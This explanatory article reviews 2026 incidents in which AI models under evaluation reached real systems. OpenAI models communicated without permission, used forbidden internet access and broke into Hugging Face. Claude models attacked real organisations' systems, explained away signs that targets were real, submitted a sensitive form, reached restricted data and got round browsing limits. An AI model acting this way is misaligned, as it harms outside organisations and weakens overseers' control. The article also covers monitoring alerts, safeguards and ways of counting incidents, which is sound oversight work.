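### Warnings that did not stop the test

OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw a model communicating without permission and cases of forbidden internet access. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On July 5, the security team opened an incident. It fixed some of the weaknesses and the tests resumed, but the people in charge did not understand the significance of what the internal team had seen. The models started breaking into Hugging Face less than a week later.

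OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is useful evidence that the monitor can recognise such behaviour, but OpenAI already knew the details of this incident, and the next one may look different. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June someone received an alert and let the test continue.

OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts should make that less likely, because staff are expected to pause the activity if they are still unsure.

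### The Astra decision

While OpenAI was still investigating, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model not involved in the incident. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

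OpenAI then paused some of its training and testing. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had shown how urgent they were.

The two events exposed different weaknesses in the framework. With Astra, the threshold triggered a response, but OpenAI had not yet decided which safeguards a Critical model would need. The Hugging Face incident involved no model that OpenAI had rated Critical, so the threshold did not trigger anything. Writing better safeguards for Critical models would fix only the first weakness.

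OpenAI seems to recognise this in its plan for the new framework. It said in August that it wanted to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, and to account for the environments models operate in. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) suggests judging the next version by whether it makes the emergency measures permanent.

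### Anthropic's tests reach real systems

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 hacking test runs. In six of them, Claude had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. An outside partner had built the test environments, and a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner had left them connected to the internet.

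Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, so Claude mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. The three models involved reacted differently to signs that the systems were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 suspected it was on the real internet but convinced itself that it was not. A newer research model stopped. Anthropic warns against reading much into this pattern, because the incidents were not a controlled comparison.

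In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but by the end of August its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both. The models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. This matters for choosing mitigations because sealing the test environment would not correct either tendency once a model has legitimate internet access.

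Anthropic also admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. It had spent the spring improving its security and had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but this effort did not cover evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. Anthropic now asks partners that test unreleased models for hacking to seal their test environments by default, tell the model what it may attack, and monitor each run in real time. It also asks them to check that every task has a solution, which fits OpenAI's finding about impossible tasks.

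### Unintended actions on ordinary websites

In October, Anthropic reported milder problems in a wider range of work. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody had intended. It submitted a sensitive form that it should not have, reached restricted data, ran commands on a server and got around limits on its own browsing. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

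Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the summer's incidents. It briefed the White House and notified the agencies, but did not name the organisations. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

The main problem here was that Anthropic had designed its August measures mainly for hacking tests, in which the model should have no internet access and any connection is a warning sign. When a model has permission to browse, connections are expected, so the safeguard has to assess each action instead. Submitting a form, for example, may be harmless on one website and serious on another. Evidence that a test environment is well sealed doesn't show how the model will behave on the open web.

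Cutting off access is a strong barrier because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. But it covers only internal evaluations, while some of the October cases came from internal use, and customers also use Claude on the web. Anthropic can also learn less about how Claude treats real websites if its tests no longer include any. Simulated websites could replace some of this evidence, but a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may take actions it would otherwise consider wrong, as the case of Mythos 5 shows.

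### What a count of incidents can show

An incident proves that a gap existed but is weak evidence of how common such gaps are. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 test runs, or 21%. In Anthropic's July review, the rate was six in 141,006, or about 0.004%.

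The first rate is about 5,000 times the second, but the two come from different situations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given one powerful model internet access. Anthropic's review covered several models and counted only unauthorised access to real systems. Neither rate applies to ordinary customers, whose models have safeguards that were switched off in the tests.

The number of known incidents also depends on how thoroughly a company searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the July search missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed this in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident dating from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other cases of similar or greater severity. That search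 started from signs of internet access, so it was not designed to find other kinds of gap, such as a missing classifier.

In a letter of September 2, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked which models, tests and period the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could confirm that there had been only three incidents. Anthropic disclosed a fourth a week later.

Several of these discoveries depended on outsiders. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems before OpenAI made contact. OpenAI's disclosure led to Anthropic's search, a tip exposed the contractors' unauthorised access, and work for METR led to the discovery of the fourth incident. Companies without such prompting may well have gaps they haven't found.

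Companies that search for safeguard failures and report them can look worse than those that don't. Anthropic says it disclosed the classifier gap partly to encourage other developers to check for the same problem. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and other states told the company to preserve documents. Such investigations are reasonable after a serious breach, but a company that never searches its records avoids them. Ranking companies by known incidents would therefore reward those that search less or don't report what they find.

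Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's disclosures modestly good news, provided the company has not left out the worst cases. Outsiders can't easily check this, but they can ask how thoroughly the company searched for incidents. If a company reviews 300 independent runs and finds no incidents, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. If it reviews 300,000 and finds none, that limit falls to about one in 100,000.

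Both figures assume that the search finds every incident. Anthropic's wider search found the four known incidents again, but a method that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. A company could test its method better by hiding many simulated incidents among its records and reporting how many the search finds.
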